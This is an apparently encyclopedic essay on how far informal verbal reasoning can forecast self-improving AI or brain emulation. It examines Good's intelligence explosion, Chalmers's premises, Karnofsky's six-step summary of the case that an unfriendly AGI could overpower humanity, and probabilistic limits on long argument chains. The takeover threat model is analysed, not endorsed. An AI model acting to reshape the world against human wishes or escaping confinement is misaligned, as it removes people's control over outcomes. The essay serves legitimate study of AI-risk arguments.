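# Can Verbal Reasoning Reliably Forecast the Outcome of Self-Improving AI or Brain Emulation?

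## The question and the arguments it concerns

Self-improving AI is AI that makes itself or its successors more capable. Whole brain emulation ("emulation" for short) is software that reproduces the functioning of a particular person's brain closely enough to behave as that person would. Since the 1950s, mathematicians, philosophers, computer scientists and science-fiction writers have tried to forecast what such systems would lead to. They have mostly used verbal reasoning, meaning informal argument in ordinary language that is not based on a formal model, statistical trend or experiment. Their conclusions range from the end of disease and poverty to human extinction. How far to trust such arguments is a question about method, and it remains open even for a reader who already believes one of the conclusions.

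(The step-by-step text that a language model writes before it answers sometimes goes by a similar name. That is a different subject. The reasoning at issue is people's.)

### Words, models, trends and experiments

A forecast is verbal when it relies on the words themselves to get from the premises to the conclusion. Forecasters can also use formal models, extrapolation or experiments. A formal model states the claim as quantities and relations between them, so the conclusion can be calculated, and a critic can change one number and see how the result changes. Extrapolation extends a trend measured over past years. An experiment is more direct. For example, a laboratory might have an existing AI system work on improving another program and record how much better the program gets. All three methods still need some words to explain why the equation fits or why the trend should continue.

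Real forecasts often combine extrapolated trends with verbal arguments, so parts of the same essay can deserve different degrees of trust. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised to see it before 2005 or after 2030. He based that window largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware, so it is mainly an extrapolated trend. He also expected the human era to end shortly afterwards, but he had no trend to extrapolate for that. He argued that people outpaced natural selection because they can try out possibilities in their heads, and that faster minds would outpace people in the same way. He wrote that for what happens after the event, he had "only analogies to point to".

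An argument with numbered premises is still a verbal argument, because the premises are sentences whose truth a reader has to judge by reflection. Numbering them does help, and the philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, recommended it for speculative theses because it shows exactly what an opponent would have to deny and the consequences of denying it.

### Self-improving AI, emulation and friendliness

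The idea that machines might surpass people by their own efforts is nearly as old as the electronic computer. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early arguments, quotes Alan Turing's 1951 remark that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers". Most later writers start from the version in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), by the statistician I. J. Good, which defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, Good argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and there would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. The term now usually means a rapid, self-reinforcing rise in AI capability caused by AI improving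 AI.

The original argument is three sentences long, and Chalmers supplies the steps it omits. A machine more intelligent than humans will be better than humans at designing machines, so it can design a machine more intelligent than the best one humans can design. If humans designed it, it can therefore design a machine more intelligent than itself. The same is true of its successor and of each machine after that, as long as every machine in the series does what it is capable of. Chalmers also points out that the argument assumes there is such a thing as intelligence and that it can be compared between systems.

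Good (1962) had reached the same conclusion three years before that paper, through a longer argument. He wrote that if people could build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, they could probably build one with that of a baby at many times the expense, and one with that of a baby Newton for a small percentage more. They could then educate the machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. This is a chain of argument, in which each conclusion serves as a premise of the next. The "small percentage" rests only on Good's judgement.

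Chalmers distinguishes the intelligence explosion from a "speed explosion", which is closer to a formal model. It assumes that computing speed doubles every two years of design work, and that machines with human-level ability take over the design. The first doubling takes them two years. They then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The total is 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years, within which speed would pass every finite limit. Chalmers notes that physics rules out infinite speed, but the sum still gives a pace that a critic can check against the assumptions, whereas Good's argument contains no such figure.

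Brain emulation would produce machine intelligence by copying the brain, so no one would first have to work out how to design a mind. Chalmers's argument has three premises: the brain is a machine, people will have the capacity to emulate that machine, and an emulation of it would be an AI. By emulation he means a simulation of the brain's internal processes in enough detail to replicate approximate patterns of behaviour. He measures intelligence here by behaviour alone, so he can set aside whether an emulation would be conscious. The three premises do not cover what would happen in a world with many emulations, which is a separate forecast.

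"Friendly" and "unfriendly" AI are older names for very capable AI whose goals do or do not lead to good outcomes for people. An AI could be polite to everyone and still be unfriendly in this sense if its goals would lead to disaster for them. The terms come from the circle around the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, where Eliezer Yudkowsky was the best-known researcher. The charity later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues give the institute's aim as reducing the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion.

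### Four things to forecast

A forecast about self-improving AI or brain emulation can concern whether the technology arrives, when it arrives, how fast its effects unfold, or whether those effects are good. The evidence for each question is different, but people tend to treat them as one because a vivid scenario covers all four at once.

Good's writings show that claims about the timing, pace and outcome of an intelligence explosion can be judged separately. In his 1965 paper he thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. Nobody did, but that error about timing does not refute his conditional claim that an explosion would follow if such a machine existed. He committed himself to little about pace beyond the word "explosion". He was undecided about whether the result would be good. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and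 Other Automata* (1959), he wrote that the explosion might lead to utopia or to the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem. By 1965 he was writing that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need make, with the proviso, quoted by Vinge, that it was "docile enough" to explain how to keep it under control.

Verbal arguments seem to help least with timing. Chalmers lists dates that advocates had proposed: 2000 from Good, 2005 to 2030 from Vinge, 2021 from Yudkowsky in a 1996 article he later disowned, and 2030 for human-level AI from the inventor Ray Kurzweil. All four expected machines to reach or pass the human level, but Good's reasoning doesn't favour any of these dates over the others. The dates came from other sources, such as hardware trends in Yudkowsky's case and estimates of when people could emulate a whole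 brain in Kurzweil's.

Chalmers deals with the difficulty by loosening the claim. His argument has three premises: there will be AI of at least human level before long; soon after that, there will be AI more intelligent than any human; and soon after that, there will be AI as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He stipulates that "before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. Each premise is also qualified with "absent defeaters", where defeaters are disasters, a lack of will, or deliberate prevention. The looser claim is much easier to defend, but it is less useful to anyone who has to make a decision this decade, and it does not address whether the outcome is good.

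### What it would mean for a forecast to be reliable

"Reliable" can also mean several things. One is calibration, which is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the predicted events happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of a hundred events a 70% chance, about seventy of them will happen.

Calibration alone is easy to achieve. Suppose that thirty of a hundred proposed technologies will work, and a forecaster gives every one of them a 30% chance. These forecasts are perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing between the technologies. A reliable method must also tell likely outcomes from unlikely ones, by giving high probabilities to most of the thirty and low ones to most of the rest.

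A forecast can also be correct even if the argument for it is poor. Chalmers doubted forecasts based on hardware because he thought the bottleneck was software, since people had yet to find the right algorithms. If a superhuman machine had appeared in 2021 because someone stumbled on such an algorithm, with hardware playing little part, Yudkowsky's old date would have been correct by luck, despite his poor argument for it. His success would then have given readers no good reason to trust the next forecast from hardware trends.

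This last requirement matters more for self-improving AI than for elections. Elections recur, so forecasters build up a record of hits and misses, but an intelligence explosion would happen at most once, and nobody can calculate a calibration score from one event. People can instead look at how similar arguments did on questions that have since been resolved, or check whether the intermediate steps of an argument happen in the order and for the reasons its author gave. Both methods require the argument to have identifiable steps.

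### A specimen argument

For a long time the institute's case was hard to examine in this way, because it lay scattered over many essays. The most convenient short statement comes from a critic. Holden Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, set it out as he understood it. He was then co-executive director of GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and people had repeatedly asked GiveWell to assess the institute. In paraphrase, his six statements are these:

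1. There is some chance that in the next 20 to 100 years someone will create an artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means a computer vastly more intelligent than humans in every relevant way.
2. This AGI will likely have a utility function, a rule that scores possible states of the world, and will seek the highest score.
3. Its superior intelligence will make it so much more powerful than humans that it can reshape the world to raise the score, and humans will not be able to stop it.
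4. It is therefore crucial that the utility function be in reasonable harmony with what humans want. A Friendly AGI would change the world for the better by human standards. An Unfriendly one would essentially wipe out humanity, or worse.
5. Unless people take great care to make the utility function Friendly, it will be Unfriendly, because the things humans value are a tiny subset of the things that are possible.
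6. It is therefore crucial to develop a "Friendliness theory", which its developers could use to build a Friendly AGI themselves or pass on to others who are building one.

Steps 1, 2, 3 and 5 are claims about what will happen, while steps 4 and 6 are conclusions about what matters and what to do. Step 3 applies only if steps 1 and 2 have come true, so its probability is a conditional probability, meaning how likely it is to be true assuming that they are. Steps 1 and 2 are hedged with "some chance" and "likely", but steps 3 and 5 use an unqualified "will".

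Self-improvement is not on the list, but it is relevant to step 1, which requires an explanation of how engineers of ordinary intelligence could produce a machine vastly more intelligent than humans. Good's argument is one explanation. Chalmers's three premises divide the same route into stages, but they cannot simply replace step 1, because he concludes that such AI will come within centuries, absent defeaters, while step 1 claims only some chance of it within 20 to 100 years.

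Karnofsky offered the summary as his own impression of the institute's beliefs, and he objected to several of the steps. The summary is probably fair, though. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the institute, read a draft before publication and commented that Karnofsky's complaints were either correct, or incorrect but not yet answered by the institute "in clear argumentative writing".

### The challenge of 2010

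Two years earlier, in August 2010, a donor to the institute who posted as XiXiDu had asked for much the same thing on LessWrong, the forum where Yudkowsky had published most of his essays. In *Should I believe what the SIAI claims?*, XiXiDu (2010) wrote that he could follow much of the reasoning but could not judge how much credence the whole deserved. He asked whether supporters could back their estimates with anything besides "a coherent internal logic". He said that German has the phrase "castle in the air" for a structure of estimates that hold one another up.

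Yudkowsky replied mostly with a reading list, and told XiXiDu that he had probably not read enough to judge. When Yudkowsky then asked critics to pick a single point, another commenter took up the phrase "castles in the air", objecting that the claims rested on long chains of reasoning that Yudkowsky had not written down formally. The commenter asked whether each link was so close to certain that the product of all the probabilities was also close to 1. That product is the right quantity to ask about, because the probability that every link holds is the probability of the first, times that of the second given the first, and so on.

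The same commenter suggested two possible answers. Yudkowsky might really be that confident in every step, in which case he could explain why XiXiDu should be too. Or the reasoning might hold even if some of its arguments failed, in which case lay readers needed to be pointed to the writings that addressed each doubt, not told to read everything first. Yudkowsky himself replied that the key predictions were simple and the long arguments only rebutted objections to them.

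Other supporters made concessions. One, in the same discussion, believed that AI would improve itself very quickly but called the arguments for this "informal and difficult to communicate". He argued that they were unnecessary, because values that nobody had deliberately built into the future could be lost slowly as well as suddenly, so the work on friendly AI was urgent at any speed. If he was right, the case does not need a forecast of how fast AI will improve, and it depends far more on step 5.

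## How error accumulates along a chain of argument

The commenter who asked in 2010 whether the product of all the probabilities was close to 1 was asking for a short calculation. If a chain of argument has steps A₁ to Aₙ, the probability that every step holds is

P(A₁, A₂, …, Aₙ) = P(A₁) × P(A₂ | A₁) × … × P(Aₙ | A₁, …, Aₙ₋₁)

where the bar means "given that". This is the product rule. With ten steps at 0.99 each, the whole chain holds with a probability of about 0.90. At 0.95 a step the figure is about 0.60, and at 0.90 a step it is about 0.35. So an author can be 90% sure of every step, which in ordinary conversation passes for being sure, and still be more likely than not to have gone wrong somewhere.

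Each factor after the first is a conditional probability, and people easily get this wrong. Take a reader who gives a 30% chance that someone will build the machine in Karnofsky's summary, and who is nearly certain that it would overpower people if it existed. Her answer for the two steps together should be close to 30%. If she instead asks herself how likely it is that a machine will ever overpower people, she gets about 30% for that too, and multiplying the two figures gives 9%. Her doubt about whether anyone builds the machine has entered the sum twice. (People who multiply may also set their figures too low, an error that Yudkowsky later named the multiple-stage fallacy.)

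### A bound for any valid argument

The product rule needs conditional probabilities, which verbal arguments rarely include. The philosopher Ernest Adams used a result that doesn't require them. An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever all its premises are, and a statement's uncertainty is the probability that it is false. In a valid argument, the uncertainty of the conclusion is never more than the sum of the uncertainties of the premises. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) credits the first proof to Patrick Suppes in 1966.

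The philosopher Dorothy Edgington (1995), in *The Logic of Uncertainty*, uses a matchbox to prove that the uncertainty of a valid argument's conclusion is at most the sum of the uncertainties of its premises. The box has length 1, and two broken matches of lengths 0.9 and 0.8 represent the probabilities of two premises. Placed lengthwise in the box, the matches must overlap by at least 0.7. The probability that both premises are true is therefore at least 0.7, and the uncertainty of the pair is at most 0.3, which is 0.1 + 0.2. The same step applies to each further premise. The conclusion is true whenever all the premises are, so it is at least as probable as all of them being true.

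Compare the bound with the case where the ten premises are independent of one another:

| Probability of each premise | All ten true, if independent | Lowest possible by Adams's bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 | 0 |

The two columns hardly differ for small doubts but differ more for larger ones, because the bound covers the worst case, in which no two premises fail together and the chance that at least one fails is as large as possible. In the most favourable case all the failures coincide, and ten premises at 0.90 are then all true with a probability of 0.90. Someone who is 90% sure of each of ten premises could therefore consistently give the whole set any probability from 0 to 0.90. The figure of 0.35 assumes that the premises are independent.

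A lottery shows the worst case. If one of a million tickets must win, "ticket 1 will lose" is almost certain, and so is the same statement about every other ticket, but the conclusion that all of them will lose is false. Adams and Levine point out that this requires a large number of premises. A valid argument from three or four nearly certain premises cannot have an improbable conclusion.

A conclusion doesn't always depend on every premise listed for it, though. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example with four premises, whose uncertainties are 1/11, 2/11, 2/11 and 4/11. Adding these gives an upper bound of 9/11 on the conclusion's uncertainty. But the conclusion follows without the premise at 4/11, and dropping it lowers the bound to 5/11. The conclusion also needs only one of the two premises at 2/11, so each counts at half weight, and the bound falls to 3/11. Yudkowsky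 replied in 2010 that his key predictions were simple and his long arguments only rebutted objections, which amounts to claiming that the predictions didn't depend on most of what he had written. That can be right for rebuttals of weak objections, but if an objection would defeat a prediction unless rebutted, the rebuttal is itself a premise and its uncertainty counts in full.

### A broken chain with a true conclusion

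Neither calculation gives the probability of the conclusion itself. They give the probability that the argument for it holds, or a lower limit on that, and a conclusion can be true even though the argument for it fails. The full formula has two terms:

P(conclusion) = P(conclusion | chain holds) × P(chain holds) + P(conclusion | chain fails) × P(chain fails)

A chain of ten steps, each with a probability of 0.90, holds with a probability of 0.35. If the conclusion would still have a 0.2 chance when the chain fails, its overall probability is 1 × 0.35 + 0.2 × 0.65 = 0.48. If that chance were 0.6 instead, the overall probability would be 0.74. The weaker the chain, the more the answer depends on the conclusion's probability when the chain fails. That estimate has to come from outside the chain, either from other routes to the same outcome or from experience with similar cases.

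In a May 2011 conversation, Karnofsky questioned Jaan Tallinn, a programmer and co-founder of Skype who supported the Singularity Institute, and the two later edited the transcript together (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011). Karnofsky objected that the institute's work required "one more assumption". Besides a sudden jump to a super-powerful machine, it required that the jump come from a computer rewriting its own source code. Tallinn agreed that the jump could come in other ways, such as through a group of emulated scientists who built their own AI in a very short time, but replied that all of them would be dangerous. Both men had a point, because they were defending different conclusions. If the assumption about source code is wrong, the conclusion that AI is dangerous can still hold for other reasons, but there are fewer other ways to support the conclusion that this institute's research will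 help.

The same formula applies to a calculated risk. In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) consider a report that puts the chance of some catastrophe at one in a billion. That is the chance of catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. Suppose there is one chance in a thousand that the argument is flawed, and one chance in a thousand of catastrophe if it is. The possibility of a flaw then adds one in a million to the risk, a thousand times the report's figure. They argue that putting the chance of a flaw at one in a thousand is generous to the report, since one study of retracted biomedical papers estimated that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all of them received the same scrutiny as papers in top journals.

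Ord and colleagues discuss a 1999 safety analysis for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator in New York State. Some people feared that it might produce a form of matter that would convert the whole Earth. In about 30 steps, physicists reasoned from the natural collisions of cosmic rays that the risk was below two in a billion per year. Ord and colleagues calculate that even a one in ten thousand chance of error per step would give a 0.3% chance that the argument was flawed, which is more than a million times the limit it put on the risk. In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom did find a flaw. The Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because nobody would be left to observe a planet that had been destroyed. Their corrected estimate put the risk below one in a trillion per year, so the conclusion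 that the collider was safe held even though the original argument for it was flawed.

*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports a talk in which the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider. Any realistic chance of an error in the argument behind that figure is more than thirty orders of magnitude larger, so the figure is a poor guide to the actual risk.

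The probabilities that people claim for an AI disaster are usually "very far from tiny", as *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) puts it. If an estimate is already around 10%, a one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw in the argument barely changes it. But verbal arguments with many steps are flawed far more often than that, so the chance of a flaw matters whatever the estimate. Allowing for it moves a very confident forecast, of disaster or of safety, back towards what one would have believed without the argument.

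### False premises, invalid steps and shifting words

A chain of argument can fail because a premise is false. For example, someone might assume that computing speed will keep doubling every two years, but the doubling might stop. The arithmetic handles this kind of failure best, since a reader can assign the premise a probability and include it in the calculation.

A chain can also break because a step does not follow, since the bound on uncertainty holds only for valid arguments. Edgington gives two examples. In the first, Mary, John and Sue take a test. If you are 90% confident that Mary will outscore John and 80% confident that John will outscore Sue, your confidence that Mary will outscore Sue should be no lower than 70%. In the second example, the same figures are for tennis matches in a tournament where everyone plays everyone. Sue could beat Mary even if Mary beats John and John beats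 Sue, so the two premises allow any probability that Mary beats Sue, including zero.

Chalmers's version of the intelligence explosion depends on whether machines can be ranked by intelligence on a single scale, as students can be ranked by test marks. If they can, a series in which each machine is more intelligent than the last moves further above the human level. If machines are more like tennis players, where A can beat B and B can beat C but C can still beat A, each machine could beat its predecessor at the tasks its designers cared about without the series making overall progress.

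Words can also shift in meaning between steps. In the same 2011 exchange, Karnofsky pictured a very capable AI that worked like Google Maps, reporting how to reach a "goal" the user gives it and doing nothing else. Tallinn answered that such systems may have goals of their own. A program that answers questions might have the implicit goal of maximizing the probability that its answer is true, and nearly every AI system has parts whose explicit goal is to maximize something. "Goal" here covers a destination a user types in, a quantity a piece of code maximizes, and an outcome in the world that a system acts to bring about. The meaning of "intelligence" also shifts. Karnofsky was thinking of an algorithm that predicts consequences well, while Tallinn pointed to what human intelligence has done to the planet in the last 100,000 years.

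Neither of them made the following argument, but it is easy to build from such material. It gives its conclusion no support, because no single meaning of "intelligent" makes both premises likely. The first premise is that a program that predicts the consequences of actions better than any person is more intelligent than people. The second is that anything more intelligent than people will reshape the world to suit its goals, as people did. The conclusion is that the program will reshape the world. A reader might think of accurate prediction when judging the first premise and of an ambitious species when judging the second, give each a probability of 0.95, and so put the conclusion at about 0.90.

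Formal work has some protection against shifts in meaning. A symbol in a model has one definition throughout, and a critic can check that every equation uses it consistently. Meanings can still shift when results pass from one model or program to another. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones. Engineers who look for such a fault can find it and correct it with a conversion factor, but nobody has a conversion factor between two senses of "intelligence".

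The chance that a word changes meaning partway through an argument is also hard to estimate. The error lies between the steps, so a reader cannot account for it by lowering the probability of any one step. She could add a factor for the chance that all the words keep their meanings, but nobody has counted how often they do in arguments of this kind. It is better to fix one meaning and state the missing premise. Tallinn did something like this when he argued that a pure predictor would be unstable, because someone need only connect it to a simple "master" program that asks it for the best action and carries it out. Because this is an ordinary claim, Karnofsky could dispute it directly. He wrote that nobody hooks their car up to Google Maps in that way, since it is neither easy nor tempting.

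Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, was also on the call and had a more fundamental worry. He found the framework of "friendly" and "unfriendly" AI so vague that he thought the most likely outcome was that the concepts "just won't apply at all to what actually happens". If he was right, it makes little sense to ask for the probability that the first very capable AI will be unfriendly, and an argument built on these concepts can fail even if no one finds a false premise in it.

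### Hume's argument that checking destroys belief

Fallible reasoners are also fallible when they estimate how fallible they are. The Scottish philosopher David Hume took up this problem in *Of scepticism with regard to reason*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739). The rules of a demonstrative science such as arithmetic are certain, he wrote, but people make mistakes in applying them. A careful reasoner must therefore consult "a kind of history" of the occasions when his understanding has deceived him, and reduce his confidence accordingly. The same fallible mind makes that correction, so it needs a further correction, and so on without end. Each correction reduces confidence further, and Hume held that nothing finite can survive an endless series of reductions, so the result must be "a total extinction of belief and evidence".

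One flaw is that an endless series of reductions need not bring confidence in a belief to zero if the reductions shrink. Suppose the first doubt lowers confidence by 1%, the second by half a percent, the third by a quarter of a percent, and so on. Together, all the doubts lower it by less than 2%.

The main reply is that doubting one's own estimate doesn't have to lower it. Suppose a forecaster gives rain tomorrow a 70% chance, then reflects that she is often wrong. If her estimates are too low as often as they are too high, the answer stays at 70%. Ord and colleagues concede that extra uncertainty raises the estimates in their cases only because the figures they examine are extremely low, and that it would reduce an extremely high estimate. Hume's procedure also fails when applied to both a claim and its denial. If their probabilities start at 0.7 and 0.3, repeatedly reducing each by a tenth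 of its value brings both towards zero, although one of the two statements must be true. The product rule is right for a chain because each step is a further condition that the argument needs, whereas rain tomorrow doesn't depend on whether the forecaster is right about her own reliability.

Ord and colleagues also apply their argument to their own paper. Suppose there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and people should take a report's estimate of one in a billion at face value, and a 10% chance that their own estimate of one in a million is correct. The average is about one in ten million. Even that much doubt about their method lowers their estimate by only one order of magnitude, and further rounds of doubt would change it again without eliminating it.

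Hume did not think anyone could live by his argument. He thought that after the first and second correction the mind strains, the ideas grow faint, and further doubts have less effect, so belief survives because of human nature, without any defence from reason. Philosophers have judged the argument harshly, and *Scepticism with regard to Reason*, a paper on its reception, quotes David Stove calling it "one of the worst arguments ever to impose itself on a man of genius". Still, the first correction is sound advice, since someone who has often gone wrong with a certain kind of argument should trust the next one less.

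### Why people trust long proofs and everyday plans

Hume also noticed that a mathematician grows more confident in a proof each time he goes over it, more so when his friends approve, and most of all when scholars generally agree. Merchants arrange their accounts so that mistakes show up, instead of relying on the skill of the person who does the sums.

By the product rule, long proofs should almost always fail. Viteri and DeDeo (2020), in *Explosive Proofs of Mathematical Truths*, calculate that with one error per thousand steps, a proof of more than seven hundred steps is more likely to have failed than not. Proofs can be far longer than that when every detail is written out. Viteri and DeDeo studied 48 proofs that mathematicians had constructed with Coq, a computer program that checks each inference. The largest, for Euclid's geometry, has 174,597 claims. They also studied four texts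 written without a machine: Euclid, Apollonius on conic sections, Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and Spinoza's *Ethics*, a work of philosophy laid out in the style of geometry.

Their explanation is that although people present a proof as a line, it is a network. The same claim comes up in many places, and several paths lead from the axioms to the theorem. Having several paths lowers the chance of failure. A chain of twenty steps, each with a 5% chance of error, has a 64% chance of failing. If the same twenty steps form two independent arguments of ten steps, either of which would be enough, the chance that both fail is 16%.

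In Viteri and DeDeo's model, a claim also gains support from the claims derived from it. For example, deriving 1 + 1 = 2 from a set of axioms is a reason to trust the axioms, because everyone was already sure of the sum. Viteri and DeDeo simulated a reader who starts out mildly inclined to believe, and whose belief in each claim depends on both the claims it rests on and the claims that rest on it. With one error per hundred steps, the simulated reader's belief in the final theorem was above 0.99 in most of the proofs, higher than the reliability of any single step. This cannot happen in a single line of argument, whatever its length. The proofs also divide into clusters of closely connected claims, so a reader can become sure of one part while still doubting another.

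These results concern belief rather than truth, as Viteri and DeDeo stress. A network containing a real error might produce the same confidence, but they had no collection of invalid proofs to test this. The figure for Spinoza's *Ethics* was about 0.91, not far below the 0.94 for Wiles's proof, although few philosophers today would give Spinoza's conclusions anything like those odds. (Wiles's figure is probably too low, because people writing for other people don't mention a common lemma every time they use it, which makes the network look thinner than it is.) A densely connected text can be convincing whether or not it is right, so the extra assurance that mathematics deserves must come largely from others being able to check the steps.

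Everyday plans also survive because people can correct failures along the way. A journey with twenty stages, each with a 5% chance of going wrong, would succeed about 36% of the time if the traveller had to commit to every step in advance. But she finds out at once when a train is late, and takes another. If she can repair nine failures out of ten, her chance of success rises to about 90%. Her confidence that she will arrive therefore rests on her ability to notice problems and respond to them.

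### Whether arguments about future AI have these protections

The steps in arguments about AI are harder to check than those in a proof. Readers can check the sum in Chalmers's speed explosion, but they can judge Good's "small percentage" only by intuition. *Leaving LessWrong for a more rational life*, by a former regular on the site, makes this complaint about the claim that people can no more predict a superintelligence than a chimpanzee can predict people. It objects that the analogy comes with no account of when it holds, and that people reason successfully about things that defy their intuition, such as string theory in eleven dimensions. It proposes that researchers treat AI as astronomers treated asteroids, by listing what they do not know and then measuring it, including how AI agents build their models of the world and how well attempts to confine them work.

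A commenter replied that mathematicians get further with theory than with experiment, that nobody can run a controlled trial on whole universes, and that the appeal to asteroids was itself an analogy. The last two points are fair. The comparison with mathematics is weaker, because theory works there when other mathematicians can check its steps, and the critic found such steps missing. The critic's proposal covers only part of the chain. Researchers can test claims about how AI systems behave on existing systems, but not claims about what a machine far beyond human ability would do.

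Redundancy is more promising. Ord and colleagues describe a deliberate example, a paper on LHC safety by Giddings and Mangano with three layers of argument, each of which matters only if the ones before it fail. First, several different physical theories imply that any tiny black hole would quickly decay. If it did not, it would probably be unable to lose its electric charge, and cosmic rays would then have shown the danger long ago. If that is also wrong, the long lives of certain dense stars rule out black holes that grow fast enough to threaten the Earth.

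Supporters of the case for AI risk could claim something similar, since Tallinn listed several ways a sudden jump might happen, and others thought that human values could be lost slowly. But extra arguments help only to the extent that they fail independently. Suppose two arguments each have a 60% chance of holding. If they are independent, there is a 16% chance that both fail. If both depend on a shared premise that has an 80% chance of being true, the chance that both fail is 25%, and no number of further arguments from that premise can bring it below 20%. Many arguments about AI share the assumption that intelligence is a single quantity and that having more of it gives more power. A small group of writers also produced most of the early arguments, so an oversight in one is likely to recur in others.

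Arguments about an intelligence explosion mostly lack the backward support that helps mathematicians, who can ask whether a theorem fits with the many others they already trust. These arguments end in an event unlike any other, so people have no independent sense of whether it is plausible, though they do have hopes and fears about it. Viteri and DeDeo found that when belief in a conclusion comes to dominate, the simulated reader's confidence in the whole proof can fall, because that confidence then depends only on the conclusion, and even the best axioms can't repair a doubt about the conclusion. A person who accepts each step because the ending feels right is in this position.

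Someone who argues that AI will pass through certain stages can still compare each predicted stage with what happens and revise the rest of the argument. This works only for stages that arrive early enough to leave time for a response, and in the fastest intelligence explosion scenarios, the important stages happen at almost the same time.

### Sequence thinking and cluster thinking

Karnofsky's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (GiveWell, 2014) addresses how to treat a long argument that has no visible flaw but also lacks these protections. He defines sequence thinking as breaking a decision into a series of questions, taking the best guess on each, and accepting whatever follows. Cluster thinking looks at the decision from several perspectives, notes which choice each one favors, and weighs them by how robust they are. He calls a view robust, roughly, if further information or reflection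 would be unlikely to change it.

Karnofsky illustrates the difference with two charities, one that vaccinates children and one that funds research that might help people to colonize space. The sequence thinker estimates the good that each does per dollar and then discounts for uncertainty. Two cuts of 50% leave the vaccination charity with a quarter of its original estimate, and cuts of 95%, 75%, 80% and 95% leave the space charity with one part in 8,000. The space charity still wins if its original estimate was more than 2,000 times the other's, which it easily might be with the whole future of humanity at stake. The cluster thinker counts the same calculation as a point in favour of the space charity but doesn't let it settle the matter. He gives an uncertain argument that one cause is 100,000 times as important as another no more weight than an equally uncertain argument that it is ten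 times as important.

Karnofsky favors such a cap mainly because one bad number can ruin a long calculation. He cites the economist Robin Hanson's case for cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them later. Hanson listed ten conditions and gave each a probability of between 50% and 80%, so their product is between 0.1% and 11%. If one of those probabilities should have been one in 100,000, the true figure would be at least 50,000 times smaller. Leaving out an equally unlikely condition would have a similar effect. Lord Kelvin made this kind of error when he calculated from the flow of heat that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, because nobody then knew that radioactive decay was heating it from within.

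Discounting for such errors doesn't fully solve the problem, because the same mind makes both the estimate and the discount. Karnofsky asks the reader to imagine being drunk and finding a persuasive argument for jumping from a height. A drunk who tries to correct for being drunk will probably get the correction wrong too, and he would do better with a rule against jumping tonight, whatever the argument. Karnofsky adds that successful forecasting systems usually combine several models and keep any one from dominating, and that expert opinion is often a good guide to the arguments one hasn't thought of.

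Under the cap, the case for friendly AI in Karnofsky's six-step summary would be one perspective among several, alongside the opinions of AI researchers and the record of similar predictions, and its weight would not grow with the number of lives at stake. But the cap is a rule for making decisions. Karnofsky says a cluster thinker may choose the vaccination charity without forming any view on how likely space colonization is, so this method does not give the probability of an intelligence explosion.

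Karnofsky acknowledges that the cap also has a drawback. It favours what people already think and do, so it holds back true but strange ideas along with false ones. He lists several ideas that he first dismissed as naive chains of logic and later came to regard as extremely important, including the views of people concerned with the long-term future on the worst global catastrophic risks. He changed his mind because he learned how much work had gone into the premises. He also thinks the world needs more sequence thinking, because it exposes assumptions to criticism and leads to the deep understanding that lets people predict well in "radically unfamiliar contexts". An intelligence explosion would be such a context, and the patterns that cluster thinkers rely on would be least useful there.

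Even with a cap, people have to make a judgment. *Big Bang, Low Bar* points out that rough, contested probabilities are all we have to work with whenever doing nothing is one of the options. Someone who gives an uncertain argument little weight has usually chosen to carry on as before.

Karnofsky compromises by using sequence thinking to explore a question and cluster thinking to make the final choice. He makes an exception for new ideas that contradict conventional wisdom and have a compelling logic. He expects most of these ideas to be wrong as first stated but to contain something important. He therefore thinks promoting them openly is worthwhile, because critics can then test and improve them, but acting on them quietly may be harmful.

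## Splitting a forecast into stages

The same prediction can look likely or unlikely depending on how its author divides it up. A conjunctive forecast comes true only if several conditions all hold, so adding a condition can lower its probability but never raise it. The opposite is true of adding a route to a disjunctive forecast, which comes true if any one of several routes occurs. People who fear an AI catastrophe often list routes to it, while people who doubt it will happen often list conditions for it.

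### Conditions and routes

Supporters of the Singularity Institute usually took the disjunctive view. In a 2011 draft, Luke Muehlhauser compared an intelligence explosion to the evolution of eyes and the emergence of markets, which can come about by many paths. Alexander Kruel, who had challenged the institute the year before under the name XiXiDu, opened his reply, *Is an Intelligence Explosion a Disjunctive or Conjunctive Event?* (2011), with a quotation from that draft.

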